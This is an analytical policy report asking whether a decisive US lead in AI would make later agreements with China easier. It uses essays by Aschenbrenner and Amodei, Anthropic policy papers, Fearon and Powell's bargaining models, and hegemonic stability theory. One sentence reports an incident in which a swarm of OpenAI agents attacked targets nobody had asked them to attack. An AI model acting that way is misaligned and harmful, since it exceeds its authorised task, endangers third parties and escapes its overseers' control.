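# Negotiating from Strength: Would a Decisive Lead in AI Make Later Agreements Easier?

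## The claim that a lead in AI makes later agreement easier

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government has some reason to want an agreement with the other about them. They could agree to report accidents, to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, or to slow development while safety research catches up. Since 2024, a number of American technologists, companies and officials have argued that the United States and its allies should first build a large lead in AI and then offer China a deal. By then, they argue, China would have little hope of winning and would gain more from the deal than from competing further.

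In this report, the *front-runner* is the state ahead in AI, and the *weaker side* is the state behind, which must decide whether to believe and accept the front-runner's offer. The proponents all treat the United States as the front-runner and China as the weaker side, although the logic would be the same if their positions were reversed. A *lead* is the time the weaker side would need to match what the front-runner's best systems can already do. People usually give it in months.

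"Easier" could mean that a lead would get the front-runner better terms, make the two sides more likely to agree at all, or make any agreement last longer. A lead could help with one of these while harming another.

### Two essays from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and blunt version of this argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts with military power, and expects *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, to do decades of weapons research in a few years. He draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks, lost 31 of its own and finished the ground war in 100 hours. In his view, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could make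 a war equally lopsided. He thinks this would hold even against a nuclear power, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its missiles and submarines before it used them.

Aschenbrenner argues that a treaty between two closely matched sides would not hold, because either could break it secretly and pull decisively ahead within months, and each would know the other was tempted to do so. Nuclear arms control was easier in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built some more would have gained little. Aschenbrenner therefore wants an alliance of democracies to lead by about two years and to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

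Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States make China an offer "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". The United States would guarantee noninterference in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, it would get limits on the spread of dangerous systems, common safety norms and a degree of stability. Aschenbrenner expects rivals to accept because they will know they cannot win. The offer is also defensive, because a rival with nothing to hope for might try sabotage or a last-ditch military strike.

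Four months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something similar in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but with different timing and terms. In the central passage, which *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* reprints, a coalition of democracies uses AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" while offering the benefits of powerful AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei likens this to Atoms for Peace, the US program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The offers therefore begin early and go first to states that are willing to join. The aim is to isolate the coalition's worst adversaries until they are better off giving up the competition than continuing it.

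The difference in terms would matter a good deal to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which could read a guarantee of noninterference as a promise that it would survive. It could hardly read a strategy for promoting democracy that way, especially since Amodei's plan also calls for democracies to use AI to defeat censorship in autocracies. The physicist Max Tegmark reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, call the strategy the "entente". Tegmark thinks it would damage US security, whatever one's politics.

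In early 2025 Amodei gave another reason not to settle for *parity*, or rough equality of power (ArnoldIT, *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle*, 2025). If China could buy millions of advanced chips, he wrote, both countries would have powerful AI, but the balance might not last. China could direct more talent and capital to military uses and build on its large industrial base, so equality in AI could end in Chinese dominance overall. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time.

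### Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months

The fullest statement of the claim is in *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic released in May 2026. It describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so when a US company makes a large advance in 2028, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and Chinese companies win customers abroad with systems that are cheaper and good enough.

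Anthropic's confidence that the United States can reach the better future comes mostly from *compute*, the advanced chips that train and run AI models. The company cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4 percent as much total computing performance as the US firm Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. That comparison excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design. Another estimate is that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

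The gap between American and Chinese models is far smaller than the gap in chips. Anthropic says American models lead by "at least several months". In Stanford FSI's interview *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the lead at six to nine months, and perhaps 18 if Chinese developers stopped *distilling* American models, or training their own systems on those models' outputs. Chinese developers also benefit from smuggling and from renting restricted chips in data centers outside China. In one smuggling case, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion.

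The 12-to-24-month lead is thus a goal that depends on laws and enforcement the United States did not have when Anthropic wrote. The company wants tighter *export controls* (rules restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China), penalties for distillation, and government support for selling American AI abroad. It also competes with the Chinese firms it wants to restrict. The journalist Alex Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, calls distillation a commercial concern that Amodei has presented as a security threat.

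Anthropic says that prospects for productive engagement with China on AI safety are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", and that a lead is a "fundamental prerequisite" if democracies are to obtain "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. The first claim is about the chance of a useful agreement and the second is about who gets the better of it, so evidence for one would not establish the other. Anthropic supports neither with a historical case or a model of bargaining. It does sketch a mechanism in which a lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, the growing coalition sets the world's AI norms, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Anthropic does not say what Beijing would receive for cooperating.

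Anthropic also disagrees with Aschenbrenner that the AI race has a finish line. It expects a continuing contest for advantage. If that is right, the United States may never reach a point where it has clearly won and can safely offer generous terms, and Beijing would have some reason to wait for the next round.

### Slowing down without giving up the lead

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the lead another use. It called for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei had changed position because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

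The plan has three steps. First, AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. The steps need not come strictly in that order.

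The plan's limit on the slowdown connects it to the older argument. American companies should slow only as far as their lead "over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", in the words Shultz quotes, allows. Amodei warns that if they slowed further, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Those projects would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if they came through safely, they could dominate democracies militarily.

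Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Chhabra estimates the existing lead at six to nine months. If both figures are about right, the United States' present lead is too short to provide the time Amodei hopes for. It would have to lengthen the lead first, or persuade China to slow down as well.

By November, Amodei (2026) had restated the third step, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as pursuing coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The earlier plan was to win first and talk afterwards. In the new version, the talks and the effort to stay ahead happen at the same time, so China would be negotiating with a government that was still restricting its supply of chips.

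China's foreign ministry initially dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering", according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Singer thinks China's position could change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Agreement would then come from shared fear, which does not obviously require the United States to be further ahead. It might even come faster if Chinese models were closer to the frontier, where such signs would show up sooner.

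### What the lead is supposed to do

The proponents give four main reasons for wanting a lead, and only some of them concern agreement.

The simplest argument is that a lead gives the front-runner time. Aschenbrenner argues that a country two years ahead can "cash in" part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment or by moving computing power from capabilities to safety research, while a country two months ahead has no such margin. A lead also eases competitive pressure. Anthropic expects that when rivals are level, companies will release models before testing them properly and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Both arguments are plausible reasons to want a lead, but they would hold even if the two countries never signed anything, so they leave open whether a lead makes a treaty more likely.

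A lead in AI could make later agreement easier by giving the leader leverage and by discouraging its rivals. The leader has more to offer, such as access to its models and chips, and more to withhold. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew on this idea when he said that the American and Chinese governments are talking about AI because the United States leads. A rival government that no longer thinks it can win should see less value in continuing to race, and so should accept terms it would once have refused.

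These uses of a lead can conflict. If the leader spends a year on safety work while the rival keeps going, the lead shrinks by a year, and the leader loses some of its leverage and some of its ability to discourage the rival. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want to use the lead for safety and for bargaining, but it may not be enough for both unless it is large or the rival also slows down.

### A lead of months and a decisive strategic advantage

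Much of the argument depends on how large the lead must be, which is ambiguous. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so great that its holder can get its preferred outcome against all rivals and keep that position. A country can be 12 months ahead without having one.

Aschenbrenner argues that a couple of years' lead in superintelligence would mean "complete dominance", and that mere months might be enough if AI systems improved themselves very quickly. Anthropic is more guarded, but it also expects an advantage in compute to produce better algorithms and then a durable lead. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that people who talk about a lead in AI usually don't say what the lead is in. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard argues that a gap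 matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, as it would if China could attack American infrastructure with tools that American defenses could not detect or counter. That is a sensible test, and being months ahead in model releases is not enough to meet it.

A 12-month lead and a decisive strategic advantage create very different bargaining positions. A front-runner that is 12 months ahead still has something to fear from its rival and something to gain from the rival's restraint, so it has its own reasons to keep a bargain. With a decisive strategic advantage, it could impose most of what it wanted. The weaker side would have no better option than to accept the deal, but the front-runner would not need to honor it, so any concession it had promised would depend on its goodwill.

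Political scientists call this kind of difficulty a *commitment problem*. A deal that both sides would prefer fails because both know that one side will later gain by breaking it. In bargaining models of war, such failures result from a *power shift*, a change over time in how well each side would do in a fight. The remedy is a *credible commitment*, a promise that the other side believes because the promiser will have an interest in keeping it or will be unable to break it. The promise "We will share the benefits once we have won" does not, on its face, meet either condition.

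### Four links in the argument

Taken as a whole, the claim needs four things to be true:

1. The front-runner can secure the lead without provoking a fight.
2. Once ahead, the front-runner will still want to offer good terms.
3. The weaker side will believe the offer.
4. The deal will last.

All four steps have to succeed. If each had an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all four succeeding would be about 41 percent. That number is only an illustration, and a deal attempted today could also fail. Aschenbrenner argues against treaties between close rivals because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. The claim therefore depends on whether waiting for a lead would make an agreement more likely to succeed than attempting one now.

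The danger of a fight comes from *preventive action*, meaning war, sabotage or other force that a state uses to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Bauschard, citing a March 2025 report by the research group FP Analytics, writes that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its time to act was running out. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were nearing human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the lead became durable. Aschenbrenner largely concedes the point and expects strong incentives for a first strike on the other side's computing clusters. But the offer in *Situational Awareness* comes only when the outcome is already clear, and the temptation to strike would be greatest before then.

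Whether a front-runner would still offer good terms depends partly on its domestic politics. Some American analysts already see little benefit to the United States in an agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, expects international AI rules, especially those China proposes, to do little to curb the rivalry and to disadvantage the United States disproportionately (NIPP 2026). People who hold that view when the lead is several months are unlikely to become more generous if it grows to two years.

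The weaker side's hardest task is to believe the front-runner's promises, since it has to judge future conduct from what the front-runner says now. It also has to want what is promised. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They still want the United States to be prepared to use threats, but as a way to encourage a mutual deal. An early reply to Aschenbrenner, *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, went further and proposed sharing the benefits of the most capable systems and even some power over them. A rival with partial control over a system would need to rely less on the front-runner's promises.

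An agreement that both sides found credible when they signed it could still fail. The lead might grow until the front-runner no longer needed the deal, or shrink through theft and distillation until the weaker side saw a chance to win. The two sides also distrust each other. NIPP accuses China of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to block their enforcement. An American government that shared this view would want ways to detect and punish violations, which China might regard as another instrument of American control.

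## What bargaining models say about power and promises

Wars harm everyone who fights them. If two governments can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree to that outcome in advance and both avoid the damage, which makes it puzzling that they ever fight. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), turned this puzzle into a simple model of two rational states. The obstacles he identified as leading rivals into war can also keep them from signing a treaty.

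Fighting in these models includes more than invasion. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) applies the same reasoning to coups, civil wars, and any other costly use of power that lets one side lock in a share of what is at stake. For the United States and China, that could include sabotaging each other's data centers.

### Why a bargain usually exists

Suppose two states, A (the front-runner) and B (the weaker side), are dividing a prize worth 1 in every period, such as the gains from advanced AI. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B per period. These costs are measured relative to how much each side cares about the prize, so a state with little to gain from winning has a high cost even if it expects little damage.

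A can expect p − c_A from fighting, so it will reject any smaller share. B can expect 1 − p − c_B, so it will let A have at most p + c_B. Any share for A between p − c_A and p + c_B (the *settlement range*) is better for both sides than a fight.

In Fearon's example, two sides, A and B, divide $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them $20. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each side on average, and both would rather accept any split that gives A between $30 and $70 than fight. If A's chance of winning rises to 70 percent, fighting is worth $50 to A and $10 to B, so A's share can be anywhere from $50 to $90. The range has moved $20 in A's favor but is still $40 wide.

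In general, the width is (p + c_B) − (p − c_A) = c_A + c_B, which does not depend on p. In this model, a lead therefore gets the front-runner better terms but does not create more room for agreement. An extreme lead reduces that room. With a 90 percent chance of winning, A would insist on at least $70, and B cannot give it more than the full $100, so only $30 of the range is left.

A lead could still change the width of the bargaining range by changing the costs of war. If AI let A disable B's forces with few losses of its own, c_A would fall and the range would narrow, because A would reject some deals it used to accept. If AI made a war more damaging to B, c_B would rise and the range would widen, but only because B would accept worse deals.

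Fearon thinks indivisible prizes are rare, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. Being first to superintelligence may look like such a prize. Powell adds that two sides could always draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as a war but without the death and destruction, though it would be hard to get the loser to respect the result.

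### A promise that A will not want to keep

If a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting nearly always exists, something must stop them from reaching it when they fight. One obstacle is that the balance of power may be about to change. Suppose A's chance of winning is p₁ today but will rise to p₂ in the next period and stay there. A makes the offers, and B either accepts or fights. A fight is final, and the winner takes the prize in every later period. Both sides discount the future, so a benefit one period away is worth δ times as much as the same benefit now. If δ is 0.9, receiving 1 in every period from now on is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

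The way to solve the model is to work backward. From the second period on, A can demand p₂ + c_B, the most that B would concede without a fight, which leaves B with 1 − p₂ − c_B per period. B can foresee this in the first period. The best A can do for B at that point is to give it the whole of the first period's prize, so the most B can get from peace is

1 + δ(1 − p₂ − c_B)/(1 − δ).

If B fights now, while its chances are still good, it can expect

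(1 − p₁ − c_B)/(1 − δ).

B fights if the second amount is larger. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and simplifying gives the condition

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ).

This holds as long as p₂ + c_B is at most 1. Above 1, A takes everything in later periods, so B's share cannot fall further. Fearon's original condition has (1 − δ)² on the right-hand side because he treats the cost of war as a one-time loss rather than a loss in every period.

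The table shows two cases in which δ is 0.9, p₁ is 0.5 and c_B is 0.2. If a period is a year, a steady income that starts next year is worth 9 times its yearly amount at that δ.

| | Small shift: p₂ = 0.55 | Large shift: p₂ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| A's share in each later period | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| B's share in each later period | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| The most B can get from peace | 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25 | 1 + 9 × 0.10 = 1.9 |
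| What B expects from fighting now | 3 | 3 |
| B's choice | Accept | Fight |

The fight in the second case is very wasteful. If A's costs are also 0.2, each side can expect 3 from it, out of a total of 10 they could have shared. A deal that gave B all of the first prize and about 0.22 of each later one would give B 3, as much as from fighting, and A 7.

A would gladly promise this. But once it was stronger, it could cut B's share from 0.22 to 0.10, and B would still accept rather than fight. B knows this beforehand, so it does not believe the promise. The commitment problem is that B needs 0.22, but A will later have to give only 0.10.

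As Fearon puts it, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. B does not expect A to attack it later, and its distrust has nothing to do with A's character. In the model each side knows exactly what the other wants, and neither is bent on conquest. Fearon thinks this fear was part of the reason Germany risked war in 1914. Russia's army was growing, and Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have pressed anyway, and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon doubts that this fear was enough to cause the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

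Aschenbrenner's offer to China would come in the model's second period. He is probably right that China would accept a deal by then, since B accepts even 0.10 in the model, but this depends on China not acting earlier to prevent that period from arriving.

### Shifts in power and levels of power

Powell shows that the same mechanism explains several kinds of conflict that scholars had treated separately. Bargaining fails when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. Inequality alone does not meet this condition. If p₁ and p₂ are the same, the left-hand side of B's condition is negative, and B never fights, however weak it is. For example, if A's chance of winning stays at 0.7 and each side's cost of fighting is 0.2, any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.9 of the prize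 is better for both than fighting, and neither expects to be able to improve on it by force later.

This supports half of what proponents of a lead claim. Once a lead is stable, agreement should be easy to reach, on the stronger side's terms. Agreement should also be possible at stable parity, on more equal terms, but the period when one side is pulling ahead is dangerous.

The speed of the change matters too. In the example, B fights if A's chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.7 in one period. If it rises in four steps of 0.05, B's condition for fighting is never met and the peace holds. But A has to give B 0.75 of the prize in the first period, then 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, before it can cut B's share to 0.10. A makes these concessions early, while B is still strong enough to insist on them. A front-runner that wants to overtake its rival peacefully should therefore move gradually and make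 its concessions in advance, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to move quickly and make them at the end. Slowing AI progress could help if it also slowed the growth of the gap.

A lead that B expects to be temporary is less threatening. Patell and Guest (2026) apply this kind of model to AI in *Demonstrating Restraint* and point out that rivals might expect to catch up or to gain an advantage elsewhere. Suppose A's chance of winning rises to 0.7 for only two periods and then returns to 0.5. Even if B gets nothing in those two periods, peace is worth about 3.19 to it, so it waits. If the advantage lasts three periods, peace is worth about 2.97, and B fights. A 12-month lead that China expected to close would thus be less threatening to China than one that Anthropic hoped would keep growing.

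These results depend partly on who sets the terms. Fearon's model lets A make every offer, so A keeps everything that the two sides save by not fighting. Powell asks whether any division could keep the peace, including one much more generous to B. In the example, B needs about 0.22 in each later period, which leaves A with 0.78. If A's chance of winning is 0.7, it would get less than that on average by fighting, so it would rather give B the 0.22. But A also has a third option, which is to offer B less. A weaker side with some bargaining power might be able to hold A to the better terms.

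A decisive strategic advantage would remove that possibility. Suppose A's chance of winning rises to 0.95 and fighting would cost it only 0.05. A could then expect 0.90 from fighting, so it would rather fight than keep 0.78 and leave B with 0.22. No division that A would respect gives B enough to make it wait, so B needs some outside guarantee.

AI might not produce such a large shift. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that Fearon himself doubts it would. In his essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If so, China's ability to retaliate would limit how far p₂ could rise.

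Historians and political scientists also disagree about how often this mechanism operates. The historian A.J.P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) calls economic shifts large and fast enough to cause such a war "exceedingly rare". AI could be an exception, and the people who most want a lead expect it to be. But the larger and faster the shift they predict, the stronger the weaker side's reason to act before it happens.

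Nuclear weapons make open war much less attractive. If fighting reduced B's payoff by 0.5 per period rather than 0.2, B would expect to gain nothing from an even fight and would accept any offer from A. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They add that either might run the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage.

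### Doubt about who is ahead

Everything so far assumes that the two sides agree about who would win. But they may disagree, which is Fearon's other main explanation for war. In the $100 example, if each side were certain of victory, each would expect $80 from fighting, and no split could satisfy both. A deal can be impossible even when both sides are much less confident. If fighting costs each side 0.2, and A puts its chances of winning at 75 percent while B puts its own at 70 percent, there is no deal that both prefer to war.

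A clear lead could remove this kind of doubt. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, lists several writers who thought that war is more likely when power is balanced. They reasoned that both sides may then expect to win, whereas an obviously weaker state gives way. This is the best support in these models for the idea that a lead makes agreement more likely, not just more favorable to the leader.

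It would work only if both sides could see the lead, and a lead in AI is hard to see. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* adds that satellites can show how large a rival's data centers are but not which algorithms run in them, and that outsiders will know even less if developers keep their best models to themselves.

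The two governments could try to settle the question by talking, but each would have reason to exaggerate. They also could not always prove their claims, because a state that reveals how it would win a war may lose the ability to win it that way. If the United States proved that it could break into China's military networks, for example, it would also show China what to repair.

Even an undisputed lead would leave the front-runner, A, unsure how much the weaker side, B, was willing to suffer. If A does not know B's costs of fighting, it has to gamble, since a larger demand brings more if B accepts but is more likely to make B fight. In Fearon's model, the amount by which A's best demand exceeds p, its chance of winning a fight, does not depend on p unless A can already demand the whole prize. As A grows stronger, it therefore asks for correspondingly more, and the risk of a fight stays the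 same.

This second kind of doubt may matter more in practice. Fearon writes that leaders in a crisis often change their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight. But he knew of no clear case in which an opponent's tough bargaining made leaders think they were less likely to win.

Removing doubt can also make war more likely. In Powell's example, Britain in the 1930s did not know at first how much Hitler wanted. It made concessions while it found out, and went to war once it was confident that nothing it was willing to give would satisfy him. A Chinese government that became certain a decisive American lead was coming might reason the same way. Patell and Guest argue that a rival needs less reassurance if it is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, or whether the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival.

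### Chips and other sources of future power

In the models above, A's power grows for reasons unrelated to the bargain. In AI, the two sides would be negotiating partly over the things that make them powerful. Fearon's 1996 paper examines this problem for territory, which a state values for its own sake but can also use to become stronger. Advanced chips are similar, because a country that gets more of them can train and run better AI, and then bargain harder next time.

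Fearon finds that a state will concede even something that shifts future power, if it can do so in small enough pieces. Suppose A's chance of winning always equals the share of the chips it held in the previous period. A starts with half of them, and δ and c_B are 0.9 and 0.2 as before. If chips had no effect on power, A could demand 0.70 of them immediately. Because chips do affect power, B would fight over a demand that large, but it will give up 0.02 rather than fight. In the next period A is slightly stronger and can ask for another 0.02, and B again prefers conceding to fighting. This continues each period, so A holds 0.70 of the chips after 10 periods and all of them after 25.

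The long-run outcome depends on how strongly power responds to a change in resources. If extra resources add relatively little to a state's chances, concessions lead toward a rough balance from almost any starting point. If small changes in resources near equality have a large effect, the side that begins ahead eventually gets everything or almost everything. AI may fit the second case. Patell and Guest mention that a small initial lead could compound into a much larger one, as it would if better AI systems helped build their successors. The weaker side could then accept one reasonable-looking deal after another and end up with almost nothing.

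A small concession, such as control of a mountain pass, can also bring a sudden jump in power, and then the model does predict war. Fearon gives the example of Finland in 1939, which refused to give Stalin some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. The Winter War followed. In AI, the jump might come when a country has enough chips to automate AI research. An agreement that left only one side above that threshold would be very hard to reach, even if it involved few chips.

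Powell thinks one side's chance of winning would have to jump quite a lot to cause a war. In Fearon's version of the model, states bear the losses from war only once, so patient states give them little weight and any jump is enough. If a war would instead permanently destroy a fifth of the benefits, one side's chance of winning would have to rise by at least 25 percentage points.

Because states can transfer power to one another, a rising state can avoid a preventive attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon notes that the European great powers sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. In the worked example, B fights if A's chance of winning rises to 0.70 but not if it stays below about 0.58. A could keep the peace by sending B enough chips to keep A's chance below that level.

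This would take away most of the advantage the front-runner was trying to gain. Amodei, who wants to keep the export controls, would have to find another way to make American promises believable.

### What the models leave out

These models are about dividing a prize of fixed size, while many of the AI agreements under discussion are meant to prevent a disaster that would hurt both sides. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with humans losing control of AI altogether. If failed talks lead to an unrestrained race, the front-runner faces that danger as well as the weaker side. Adding it to c_A and c_B widens the settlement range whatever the balance of power. Fear of a shared disaster may therefore raise the chances of agreement more than a lead would.

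The basic models also leave out the cost of staying strong. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Anthropic expects the competition in AI to continue indefinitely, so a front-runner might one day face the choice Powell describes. The money both sides could save by racing less is another reason to agree.

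The models have only two actors, each a single decision-maker with fixed aims. In reality, the United States has allies, Taiwan makes many of the advanced chips, and private companies build the AI systems. Other countries might punish a front-runner that broke its word, which would make its promises easier to believe. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, such punishment is the main way states can deter each other from breaking agreements, but it would stop working against a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

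Patell and Guest also point out that a rival might trust the current American leaders and still worry about what they or their successors would want once they had overwhelming power. Leaders have their own interests, too. Powell describes a case in which two states would both gain from a settlement, but the faction governing one chooses to fight because a victory would help it stay in office. A front-runner's leaders could similarly refuse a good AI agreement if looking tough on China won them votes.

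Finally, a fight in Fearon's 1995 model ends the relationship, whereas real states deal with each other for decades and over many issues. A front-runner might keep a promise it would otherwise break, to protect its other agreements. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) suggests that this only partly solves the problem. In its model, states first bargain over a deal and then have to enforce it. A longer future makes the deal easier to enforce, but it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will live with them for longer.

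Actual people may not bargain as these equations predict, a question that Tingley (2011) took into the laboratory.

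## Hegemonic stability theory and why a dominant state might restrain itself

In the bargaining models, the front-runner uses its strength to take a larger share of a fixed prize. *Hegemonic stability theory*, which grew out of economic history, allows that a strong state may make the prize larger. It holds that international order and cooperation depend on a *hegemon*, a state far more powerful than any other, that is able and willing to sustain them. If the theory is right, a large American lead in AI could make possible some agreements that two equal powers would fail to reach.

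### A leader that pays and a leader that coerces

The economist Charles Kindleberger set out the idea in *The World in Depression* (1973). Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, traces it partly to Kindleberger's work on the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for postwar Europe, through which he saw how much a rich state could do to steady other economies. Kindleberger thought some country had to keep its market open to imports, lend abroad when business was bad, and supply emergency credit in a crisis. Britain had done this in the late nineteenth century, and the United States did it after 1945. Between the wars, Britain could no longer afford to do so and the United States was unwilling, which Kindleberger believed was why the Depression was so deep and long.

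In this account, economic stability is a *public good*. Countries benefit from it whether or not they help pay for it, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others, so each is tempted to let someone else pay. A hegemon may gain so much from stability that it will bear most of the cost, which is to the weaker states' advantage.

Political scientists kept the idea of a hegemon but attributed more selfish motives to it. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, argues that a hegemon wants open trade because trade raises its income and, while its technological lead is growing, speeds up its economic growth. Openness also gives it leverage, since a large and advanced economy would lose less than its partners if trade stopped. It can offer access to its own market to states that open theirs, and punish those that don't by withholding aid or undercutting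 their exports in third countries. Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) turned this into a general theory. In Cohen's summary, the strongest states build an international order that serves their interests, and rising powers try to change its rules once they expect to gain more than they would lose by trying.

The benevolent and coercive versions of the theory predict quite different deals for China. A benevolent front-runner would pay more than its share of the cost of making AI safe, and China would benefit even if it contributed little. A coercive front-runner would write the rules in its own favor and use chips and models to penalize refusal. Aschenbrenner's promise to share the benefits of superintelligence sounds like the benevolent version, while Anthropic's hope of "favorable terms" sounds more like the coercive one.

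The front-runner might behave in both ways, depending on the issue. Preventing humans from losing control of AI is close to a public good, because every country gains from it. Access to advanced chips is not, since the United States can sell them to one country and refuse another. Kindleberger's logic therefore gives the front-runner a reason to be generous with safety research, but no comparable reason with chips.

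### What the historical record supports

Krasner tested his argument against six periods of trade history, using tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and the concentration of trade within regional blocs. The argument explained three of the six periods.

| Period | Leading economy | What happened to trade | Does the theory explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Became more open | Yes |
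| 1880–1900 | Britain, starting to decline | Became somewhat more closed | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, declining further | Became more open | No |
| 1919–1939 | United States, already the largest | Became much more closed | No |
| 1945–1960 | United States, dominant | Became more open | Yes |
| 1960 to the mid-1970s | United States, in relative decline | Stayed open | No |

The interwar failure matters most for AI. The United States had the power to lead, and Krasner thinks more open trade would have served its interests, yet it raised tariffs in 1922 and 1930. He blames a century of protection, which had built up industries that feared imports. Congressional committees gave those industries an easy way to influence tariffs. It took the Depression and a world war to change the policy. Britain had the opposite problem, because its bankers and exporters kept it committed to free trade long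 after its lead had begun to shrink.

The plan to win the AI race first and cooperate afterwards requires this kind of reversal. Years of export controls and subsidies would give companies, officials and voters a stake in continuing them. The leading country's government might then find a generous offer to China harder to make than it had expected when the race began.

A hegemon's order has also tended to reach only as far as its influence. Britain could neither tempt nor force the United States to give up its tariffs, because the American economy was already larger than Britain's by 1860 and American technology was advancing quickly. After 1945 the Soviet Union stayed in its own bloc, outside the American-led order. China, with its large economy and its own AI industry, resembles these two outsiders more than it resembles the smaller states that joined.

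### Cooperation without a hegemon

Snidal (1985) points out in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* that the theory assumes states cannot organize collective action among themselves. He uses simple formal models to show that, without this assumption, a hegemon's decline can leave states better off as a group and the gains more fairly divided. A hegemon would then be one of several possible bases for cooperation, and sometimes a worse one than the alternatives.

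Robert Keohane, who had given the theory its name, made a related criticism in *After Hegemony* (1984). As Cohen explains it, the logic of public goods does not require a single provider. A few states can provide the good together if each makes its contribution conditional on the others' and the group is small enough for each to see what happens when it stops contributing. In AI the group might need only the United States and China. But conditional cooperation works only if each side can tell whether the other is cooperating, and Aschenbrenner argues against a treaty between equals because he thinks neither side could tell in AI. Better verification would therefore weaken the case for seeking a lead first.

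Keohane also argued that institutions can sustain cooperation after the hegemon that built them has weakened, because they supply information and make cheating less tempting. This would strengthen the case for a lead, since an agreement signed during even a few years of American advantage in AI might outlast that advantage.

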